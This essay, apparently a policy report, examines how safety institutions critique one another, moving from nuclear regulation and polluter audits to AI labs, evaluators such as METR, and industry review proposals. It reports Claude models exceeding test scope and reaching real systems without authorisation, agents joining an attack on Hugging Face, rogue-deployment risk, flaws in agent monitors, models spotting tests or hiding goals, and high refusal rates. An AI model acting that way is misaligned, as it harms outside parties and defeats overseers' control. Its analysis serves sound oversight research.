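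In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and described the relationship between the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as regulatory capture. It also found that TEPCO and the regulator NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. TEPCO did not prepare for one, and NISA did not require it to. In the 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked operators for reasons why it didn't need to plan for a long loss of power.

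Foreign peers and a domestic inquiry reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same regulator's independence. The inquiry interviewed more than a thousand people over about six months, could demand documents, and knew what had happened. The peers had a week and relied largely on what their hosts told them. They could have missed NISA's real relationship with TEPCO even if they weren't lenient.

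But the peers did know that NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and they made only a mild suggestion about it. The IAEA sends these teams only when a government invites them, and the peers' own agencies may be reviewed next, so they had reasons to be tactful. Their published findings can't show how much of the mildness came from tact and how much from ignorance.

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. An IAEA team reviewed the new body for nearly two weeks in January 2016. It praised the authority's independence and openness, but made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. In particular, it wanted Japan to reform its rigid inspection rules and give inspectors free access to nuclear sites, and parliament changed the law the following year.

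The 2016 reviewers had no more power over Japan than their predecessors, but the new authority had already identified some of the problems itself, and foreign criticism helped it argue for changes in the law. Visiting peers seem to be much better at helping a regulator that wants to improve than at exposing one that has something to hide.

### Why American nuclear operators are strict with each other

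A strong example of strict peer review comes from the same industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

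INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people borrowed from other operators to each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview them and write a confidential report. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, the companies' chief executives learn how everyone's plants did, which is embarrassing for anyone near the bottom. A bad rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer takes ratings into account.

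The Peach Bottom case shows that INPO could put strong pressure on a company's leaders, but needed a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board, harshly blaming senior management. The company's chairman and president left their posts soon afterwards. Rees describes the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, whose presence made companies take INPO seriously.

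American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by 1990 than in 1980. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so the drop can't be credited to INPO alone. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped it.

Japanese operators depended on one another just as much. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had shut down, including those the tsunami never touched. Yet before the accident, the operators' own safety organisation had much less authority than INPO, and they founded a stronger one on the American model only afterwards. Companies may not hold each other to strict standards until an accident convinces them that they depend on one another.

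### When a peer has reason to criticise

A simple inequality brings these cases together. Suppose an organisation finds a serious fault at a peer. It does better by criticising if

fD + G > rH

D is the reviewer's loss if a disaster happens at the peer, and f is how much the criticism would reduce the chance of that disaster. G is any business the reviewer would win from a discredited rival. The terms that weigh against criticizing are r, the chance that the criticism backfires on the reviewer, and H, the harm if it does.

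In a hypothetical case, a disaster would cost the reviewer $500 million, and criticism would make it one percentage point less likely, so fD is $5 million. If there is a 30% chance of retaliation that costs $10 million, rH is $3 million, and the reviewer should speak up. If the disaster would cost only $100 million, fD is $1 million, and the reviewer should stay silent unless criticism could also win it at least $2 million of business.

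American nuclear operators had a large D because of Three Mile Island. Pressure from the insurer, the other chief executives and the NRC raised f by making a company likely to fix the fault. Retaliation was difficult because INPO issued the rating rather than a neighbouring company. The operators also mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so G was close to zero and they had little reason to exaggerate one another's faults.

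| | Would a disaster hurt the reviewers? | What followed a bad review? | Who could read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large audit firms | Only through the profession's reputation | Possible loss of clients | Anyone |
| States at the UN | Usually not | Embarrassment and promises | Anyone |
| NISA's foreign reviewers, 2007 | Yes, through public fear of nuclear power | Nothing binding | Anyone |
| INPO | Yes, severely | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible attention from the NRC | Operators, and NRC staff by arrangement |

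The strictest reviewers in the table are also the most secretive, probably because public criticism can harm the whole industry. If one auditor publicly condemns another, investors may start to doubt all auditors and politicians may decide to regulate them. This harm adds to H only when the criticism is public, so peers with a shared fate have a reason to be harsh in private and discreet in public. eBay buyers and Upwork clients behaved similarly, though for different reasons.

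This secrecy seriously limits what the public can learn about a company's safety. INPO can make plants safer without disclosing which ones are dangerous. The public still has some protection because NRC staff can read INPO's reports and have the power to act on them.

Competition creates a different problem. If G is large, a reviewer has reason to criticise a supposed fault even when it poses no danger (f = 0).

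### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results at the same time in August. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* reported that the companies wanted to find blind spots in their internal evaluations and show that rivals could work together on safety. Each company gave the other access to models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

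Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs, in simulated conversations. But it judged that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI tested two Claude models and found that they were good at following the deploying business's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less good at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards. In one test of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

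Both companies published specific criticism of named models, although the arrangement seemed likely to discourage honest criticism. They reviewed each other directly, each had agreed to the other as its reviewer, and neither was obliged to fix any faults. Publishing at the same time may have helped, as it did on Airbnb, because neither could wait for the other's public verdict before deciding how harsh to be. It would help less if they had already exchanged drafts.

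Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most informative result, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and gained nothing commercially by suggesting that a rival's model might be better aligned than its own. OpenAI's review was not very flattering, so the praise is unlikely to have been a courtesy in return.

The criticism did OpenAI fairly little harm. All the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the results came out, so it could reply that the new model had improved on some of the same weaknesses. If Anthropic had found a serious fault in GPT-5 a week before its release, publishing that finding would have been a much better test of both companies.

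Access between rivals is also fragile. Around the time of the exchange, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint tests.

Companies can test each other's public models without any exchange. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI models to look for bad behaviour in other models, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The ranking may well have been accurate, but Anthropic had built the test and was grading its own newest model against its competitors' models. Anthropic published the tool, so outsiders could at least rerun the test.

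Researchers could test whether the exchange softened the results by giving both companies the same conversations with unnamed models. Each company would grade half of them believing that its rival was grading the company's models at the same time, and the other half believing that no rival would reply. Milder grades in the first half would suggest that the companies, like eBay's buyers, soften their reviews when they expect one in return.

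The joint tests did not lead to a regular exchange of unreleased models. As of July 2026, companies in the Frontier Model Forum shared information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other, but not unreleased models, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Musk's plan for rivals to review one another

In that July interview, Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two with each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had raised. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, which is similar to the old argument for letting auditors review each other.

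In September, Musk went further and proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, several Chinese companies and his own xAI run a shared set of safety tests on one another's models before release, according to *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026). He said competitors would be "raising the alarm if they see concerns", instead of each company evaluating its own models.

The plan has some strengths. Competitors know better than almost anyone how these models fail. A fixed set of tests would make it harder for a reviewer to go easy on a friend or to invent a special test for an enemy. With several reviewers, no two companies could protect each other by trading favours. Pre-release testing, unlike the 2025 exchange, would also come early enough for a fault to affect the launch.

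Companies that run the same tests will all miss the problems those tests don't detect, so their agreement would add little to one company's opinion. Companies could also train their models to do well on tests they knew in advance. The 2025 exchange was better in this respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic each used its own methods.

Commercial incentives also complicate these reviews. A company could delay a rival's product by raising a false alarm, or use early access to learn what it had to beat. Curi reported that some people thought labs were unlikely to review each other's models because they competed so fiercely. Musk and Altman have fought in court over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Musk said he would set personal differences aside, but many readers would struggle to trust even an accurate xAI report on an OpenAI model.

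eBay's reform suggests one way to reduce retaliation, which is to publish only the average of the competitors' scores. Among five companies, though, each model would have only four possible reviewers, and their technical comments might easily give them away. An average would also bury the most useful result, a single reviewer who had found a fault that the rest had missed. It might be better to have a neutral party collect the reports and publish every serious finding without naming the company that made it.

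An AI company's mistakes can hurt its competitors. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some members of Congress called for more regulation of AI models, which would affect OpenAI's competitors too. This gives the companies a reason to stop one another's worst mistakes, but also to settle them quietly. Musk's plan depends heavily on the government as a last resort, yet the US testing centre has no enforcement powers, so a company that ignored its rivals' concerns would have much less to fear than Philadelphia Electric did.

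A proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has more in common with INPO. In July 2026 he suggested a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the body would test models before release, and that its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

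A permanent body with its own staff would make retaliation harder, because a company that disliked a verdict couldn't give its reviewer a bad review in return. The body would still depend on the industry's money, as INPO does. But INPO's members also share an insurer, so each pays part of the cost when another is careless. AI companies could copy this by pooling their insurance against serious incidents and charging more to members with poor safety ratings. They would then have a financial reason to question a rival's generous rating.

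## How often AI safety institutions criticise one another

When AI safety institutions criticise one another, the target is usually an AI company, since the companies build the models that the other institutions examine. Other institutions also receive criticism, and some of the sharpest comes from organisations with close ties to the one they criticise.

### Who has criticised whom

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had misbehaved while the institute was testing its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Two years earlier, the institute had referred to the models it criticised only by colour names.

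The incident also reflected badly on the institute, because its test had let the model reach the outside world. Anthropic pointed out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and had since stopped doing so. In October Anthropic and the institute published separate accounts of the model's behaviour side by side.

Anthropic has also described a fault in an outside evaluator's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had a motive to mention the misconfiguration, since it makes the models look less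 culpable, but it also matters to anyone judging what the models did.

Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. It found the fourth only after it began collecting transcripts to share with METR, and it then widened the search to about 481 million. Preparing for an outside review exposed a problem before the reviewer wrote anything, a benefit that would not be included in a count of published criticism.

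OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is much gentler. It observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and recommends ways to design more valid tests.

Evaluators have criticised government institutes mainly by commenting on their drafts. In September 2024 METR suggested that the US institute expand its guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities and on making safeguards robust, according to METR's *Updates*. In January 2025 METR made a more basic criticism, that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage AI's risks. The British and American institutes and METR itself all did such testing. Apollo Research made a similar argument in 2026.

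Some criticism of evaluators comes from within their field. The Center for Democracy and Technology belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, yet its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that true auditing of frontier AI does not exist yet. It criticises assessors for paying little attention to a company's safety culture and management, and companies for often updating their systems without letting outsiders retest them.

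These criticisms concern outside assessment in general. Bak-Coleman, who is not part of the evaluators' circle, went further and objected to particular disclosures by METR. Curi reported that other critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism.

Advisory bodies are poorly placed to criticise anyone publicly. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that its expert panel gave only technical feedback, and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. The panel has representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, so it would probably struggle to agree on criticism of a named company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could agree more easily, but they usually keep their findings private.

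Advisory bodies have also attracted some criticism. In 2024 AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

Funders can show disapproval by declining to renew a grant, which the public may never notice. Evaluators have an obvious reason not to criticise the funders who support them. Gyges and Bak-Coleman have criticised the field's donors for their stakes in AI companies, but both are outside commentators.

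| Critic | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Company | METR judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Government institute | Company | The UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had affected real organisations during a test |
| Company | Company | Anthropic found two OpenAI models too willing to help with harmful requests |
| Company | Government institute | Anthropic pointed out that the UK institute had left internet access on |
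| Company | Evaluator | Anthropic linked four incidents to one partner's tests |
| Evaluator | Government institute | METR asked for fuller guidance in a US draft |
| Evaluator | Evaluators in general | The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that assessment could protect companies more than people |
| Outside commentator | Evaluator | Bak-Coleman found loopholes in the AEF-1 standard and a gap in METR's disclosures |
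| Outside commentator | Advisory body | AI Lab Watch's author questioned the power of Anthropic's trust |
| Outside commentator | Funder | Gyges objected to donors who also invest in Anthropic |

The table contains only selected examples. Funders and advisory bodies don't appear in it as critics, but that doesn't prove they never criticise their peers.

### What companies do about adverse findings

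The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counts published findings about frontier models and the responses to them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the Harvard centre gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

Casper and colleagues classed 211 findings as adverse, about 19% of the total and roughly one for every two reports, so evaluators as a group do publish bad news. A finding counted as adverse if it concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that may be a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

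The researchers then checked whether companies had responded to 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. They looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented the change and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

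These figures measure how companies and governments respond to criticism, not how candid the evaluators were, because the count can't include findings that evaluators softened beyond recognition or never published.

The figures could also make companies look less responsive than they are. A company may fix a fault without saying who found it, perhaps to avoid admitting that the fault was serious. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, instead of 14%. Some evaluators tell a company about a problem before publication, and a fix made at that stage is easy to miss. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

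Still, a company that fixes a fault can easily look responsible by saying so. Companies almost always publicise their safety work, so their silence is at least some evidence that they did nothing.

Evaluators could become less candid if companies don't respond to their findings. An evaluator that risks its access by publishing a finding gains less if it expects the company to ignore it, so criticism can weaken even if the fear of losing access doesn't grow.

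The Belfer Center data could help show whether ties to AI companies make evaluators less critical. Someone would need to separate evaluators that relied on the company for access from those that used only public models, then compare how often each group reported adverse findings from similar tests of the same model. Comparing the groups without matching their tests would be misleading, since academics and government institutes often test for different dangers.

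### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best evidence of how a connected evaluator behaves. Anthropic argues in the reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR checks the argument. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. It also lists a review of some of OpenAI's methods, but none of a risk report by Google, Meta or xAI. Counting criticisms would therefore make Anthropic look worst, mainly because it has invited the most review.

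The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR welcomed the exercise but warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* grades 15 of Anthropic's claims. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 7 of them but agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

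METR had two main objections. The first was that a model may notice that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The second was that Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model's abilities were limited.

METR's grading scale helps explain how it could find so many problems in the report and still agree with its key conclusion. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues, but this follows from its agreement with the conclusion and isn't further evidence in Anthropic's favor.

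METR softened or dropped some of its criticisms after Anthropic privately sent it more information. It downgraded one, about whether Anthropic's training encouraged the model to seek power, from significant to minor. It dropped another, about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Readers can see that METR changed its mind, but not all of the information that persuaded it.

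A fair reviewer should drop a criticism after hearing the answer, whereas an outsider might have gone on repeating a mistaken complaint. But an overly trusting reviewer would also drop the criticism. The correspondence didn't always help Anthropic, which admitted that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at covert misbehaviour. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments had flaws nobody had noticed.

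METR published reviews of both the version of the report it first received and a later revision, and recommended that readers use the first. This sensible habit stops a company from avoiding public criticism by fixing the report before the public reads it.

METR's review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought Anthropic's survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a "no" and for overlooking the danger that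 AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work itself.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed anyway because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

This review found that the risk was very low but that Anthropic had failed to show this, so a company and a critic could each quote it truthfully for their own purposes. The criticism matters more for the future, because a weak method that happened to give the right answer for Opus 4.6 could give the wrong one for a stronger model.

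The next two reviews covered different sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR's team changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

In the November review, which covered automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

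METR also objected to Anthropic's wording in the public version of the August report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

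METR needed access to make this criticism, because it compared a public document with a private one. The criticism is embarrassing for Anthropic because it concerns how openly the company describes a danger that its own chief executive has emphasised. METR published it while several METR staff were working inside Anthropic, which suggests that close access does not silence evaluators altogether.

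### METR's investigations

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected this to become a bigger problem within months.

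This is an alarming conclusion for companies to have helped produce, and the public report did not need their approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and their review led only to minor edits and additions. But METR avoided comparing the four companies, so none of them had to answer for the result individually.

METR has been more specific about individual companies. In March 2026 it reported that an employee had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents during a three-week visit. In October it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where an employee worked with someone from Redwood Research. Both companies had asked for or permitted an attack on their defences, so finding weaknesses was the purpose of the visits and unlikely to offend anyone.

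METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, a failure that OpenAI had not asked for. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and about similar patterns across the industry.

METR showed some courage in criticising OpenAI, its partner, before legislators who could regulate the company. But the attack was already public and had a victim outside OpenAI, so METR was explaining a known failure. An evaluator that discovered an equally serious but secret failure would find it harder to decide whether to publish, because publication would hurt OpenAI much more.

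### How less connected critics compare

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes almost the same complaint as METR's May review, though it was written without special access. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish strong test results but usually fail to explain why those results suggest the models are safe, especially for biological and cyber threats. It also argues that the companies underestimate their models by not drawing out their full abilities.

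The outside critic applied this verdict to three companies, whereas METR applied it to one section of one report and then reassured readers about the risk. METR's ties to the company might explain the difference in tone, but so might its own tests of Opus 4.6, which gave it positive grounds for reassurance. A critic who only reads company reports can show that an argument fails, but will find it harder to show that its conclusion is still true.

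METR and an independent commentator, Mowshowitz, both reviewed the August 2026 report, so their reviews can be compared more closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections, "but then forgets that it conceded them" and leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threats.

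This is much blunter than METR's suggestion about "roughly two", but each critic raised a serious problem that the other did not. Mowshowitz questioned the report's logic and its choice of dangers. METR reviewed particular sections, so it had less reason to consider what the whole report had left out, but it could compare the report's public claims with private data.

METR's staff can be blunter when they write for themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the November assessment and did not see the unredacted version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's policy defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors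 that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's formal review called a crossing plausible, while Cotra called it likely. But the review covered models from July and Cotra wrote in November, so the difference may be due as much to the passage of time as to institutional caution.

Outsiders are also more willing to give grades. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The highest score was 35% and the lowest was 8%. How low the scores are depends heavily on how demanding the criteria are, so the gap between the best and worst companies is more informative. METR's *Common Elements* surveys the same kind of document but describes what the policies share, so it doesn't show this gap.

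*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, also names companies, but mixes praise with criticism. It argues that companies should report how dangerous a model is both before and after they add safeguards. It calls OpenAI the most transparent about its o1 model, but criticises it for not yet being as open about o3, which already powered a product in use.

Other outsiders look at harms that evaluators such as METR rarely study. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 outside evaluations, covering subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found that the developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and getting worse in some areas, including environmental impact. An evaluator can criticise developers freely over the risk of rogue AI agents and still not study these subjects,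 so counting its criticisms would be a poor way to find out what it had overlooked.

The US centre's 2025 report on DeepSeek was harsher than most evaluators' reports on American companies, and it compared developers directly, which METR avoided doing. But the centre had no partnership with DeepSeek to protect, and its government wanted American models to look better. The contrast is equally consistent with ties to developers softening criticism and with rivalry sharpening it.

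Evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that their incentives favour dramatic findings about what a new model can do, because such findings attract press coverage and spread on social media. He suggests that evaluation companies should be more strictly commercial, with less of a mission of their own, and that government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry should hire and direct them.

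Alarming results might also appeal to donors who worry about AI. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though this doesn't show that alarming results attracted the money. If Leicht is right, ties to companies encourage evaluators to be mild, while publicity encourages them to be dramatic. An evaluator could respond to both pressures by being dramatic about what AI in general can do and careful about what one company has done wrong.

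### Whether evaluation makes companies look legitimate

Some critics object to AI evaluation itself, even when evaluators are frank. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe, and that evaluators reverse this burden of proof by accepting that companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerously capable.

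The essay adds that many experts expect the worst risks to arise while companies are developing a model, not after they release it. It points out that evaluators admit they can't establish that a system is safe. The UK institute, for example, says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. If governments and the public still feel reassured because someone is checking, evaluation helps companies continue work that the evaluators can't vouch for. A frank evaluator could even do more harm than a timid one, because its good reputation makes the company look better supervised.

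Companies hope for reassurance from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, wrote in a technical report that such assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". It also mentioned independent methods and extra expertise. Companies are well placed to get this reassurance because, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they largely control what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

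METR has replied in part by playing down its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR's top priority is developing the science of evaluation, and that whether it also carries out audits depends on factors such as access and hiring. Lucas Sato of METR defended OpenAI's pre-publication review of METR's GPT-5 report on similar grounds, writing that the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". These disclaimers are honest, but few readers of a system card will see them.

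A better reply is that evaluators did not set the burden of proof. In most countries companies may release a model without proving that it is safe. If every evaluator closed, they could still do so, and the public would know less about the models. Critics can answer that governments might have passed stricter laws if they had not been able to point to evaluations. The Belfer Center's count of one binding action from 211 adverse findings shows that evaluations have seldom led to binding rules, but it doesn't show whether they prevented any.

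Risk reports partly answer the objection. Anthropic has to make a positive case that a model's risks are low, and METR can say that the case fails, as it did in May. But METR could not make Anthropic restrict the model afterwards, and a burden of proof has little force if a company faces no consequences for failing to meet it.

METR's November assessment shows that the same report can earn a company credit and help people who want to restrain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave "kudos to Anthropic" for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report. He also used METR's findings to argue that time was running out, and urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

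## Rules on payment, selection and reply that protect criticism

METR can criticise Anthropic from inside the company because Anthropic has agreed to it, and Anthropic could withdraw that agreement. Other industries have tried to make critics less dependent on goodwill by changing who pays a reviewer, how long the reviewer stays, who investigates failures and who has to respond to the findings. All of these rules have drawbacks, and the evidence for them ranges from a good experiment to almost nothing.

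### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

As safeguards, this system required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

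Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old rules. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
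- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were below the limit but suspiciously close to it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

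Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one. They already knew how to measure emissions accurately, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The fall was mostly in water pollution and was concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

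The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four together. There is some weaker evidence for accuracy pay, since reported pollution fell through the first year and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked on their own, because auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a recent surprise visit.

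The experiment does not show that a central pool or a random draw would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others, because a factory could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment. Anyone who cites the Gujarat experiment in support of a central fund for AI evaluators should therefore also want someone to repeat the evaluators' work.

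Back-checking is harder in AI. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it can't measure whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low". There are also fewer chances to catch a bad evaluator. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. At the same rate, an evaluator that publishes two misleading reports a year has only a 36% chance. With so few reports, though, a government could afford to check most of them.

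*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, suggests that AI evaluators could be tested the way forensic laboratories test their staff, using simulated cases with known answers. The laboratories sometimes don't tell staff which cases are simulated. Such tests would help with judgments nobody can measure directly.

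Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. More honest reporting might change AI companies' behaviour less than it changed that of Gujarat's factories, because no regulator with similar powers backs American evaluators.

### Who else has separated payer from reviewer

Credit ratings offer some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

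The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and neither answers to the funders. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two famous studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings. This is one encouraging case, but the agency had relied on those studies for its regulations, so either result would have pleased one of the funders.

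### Rotating nuclear inspectors

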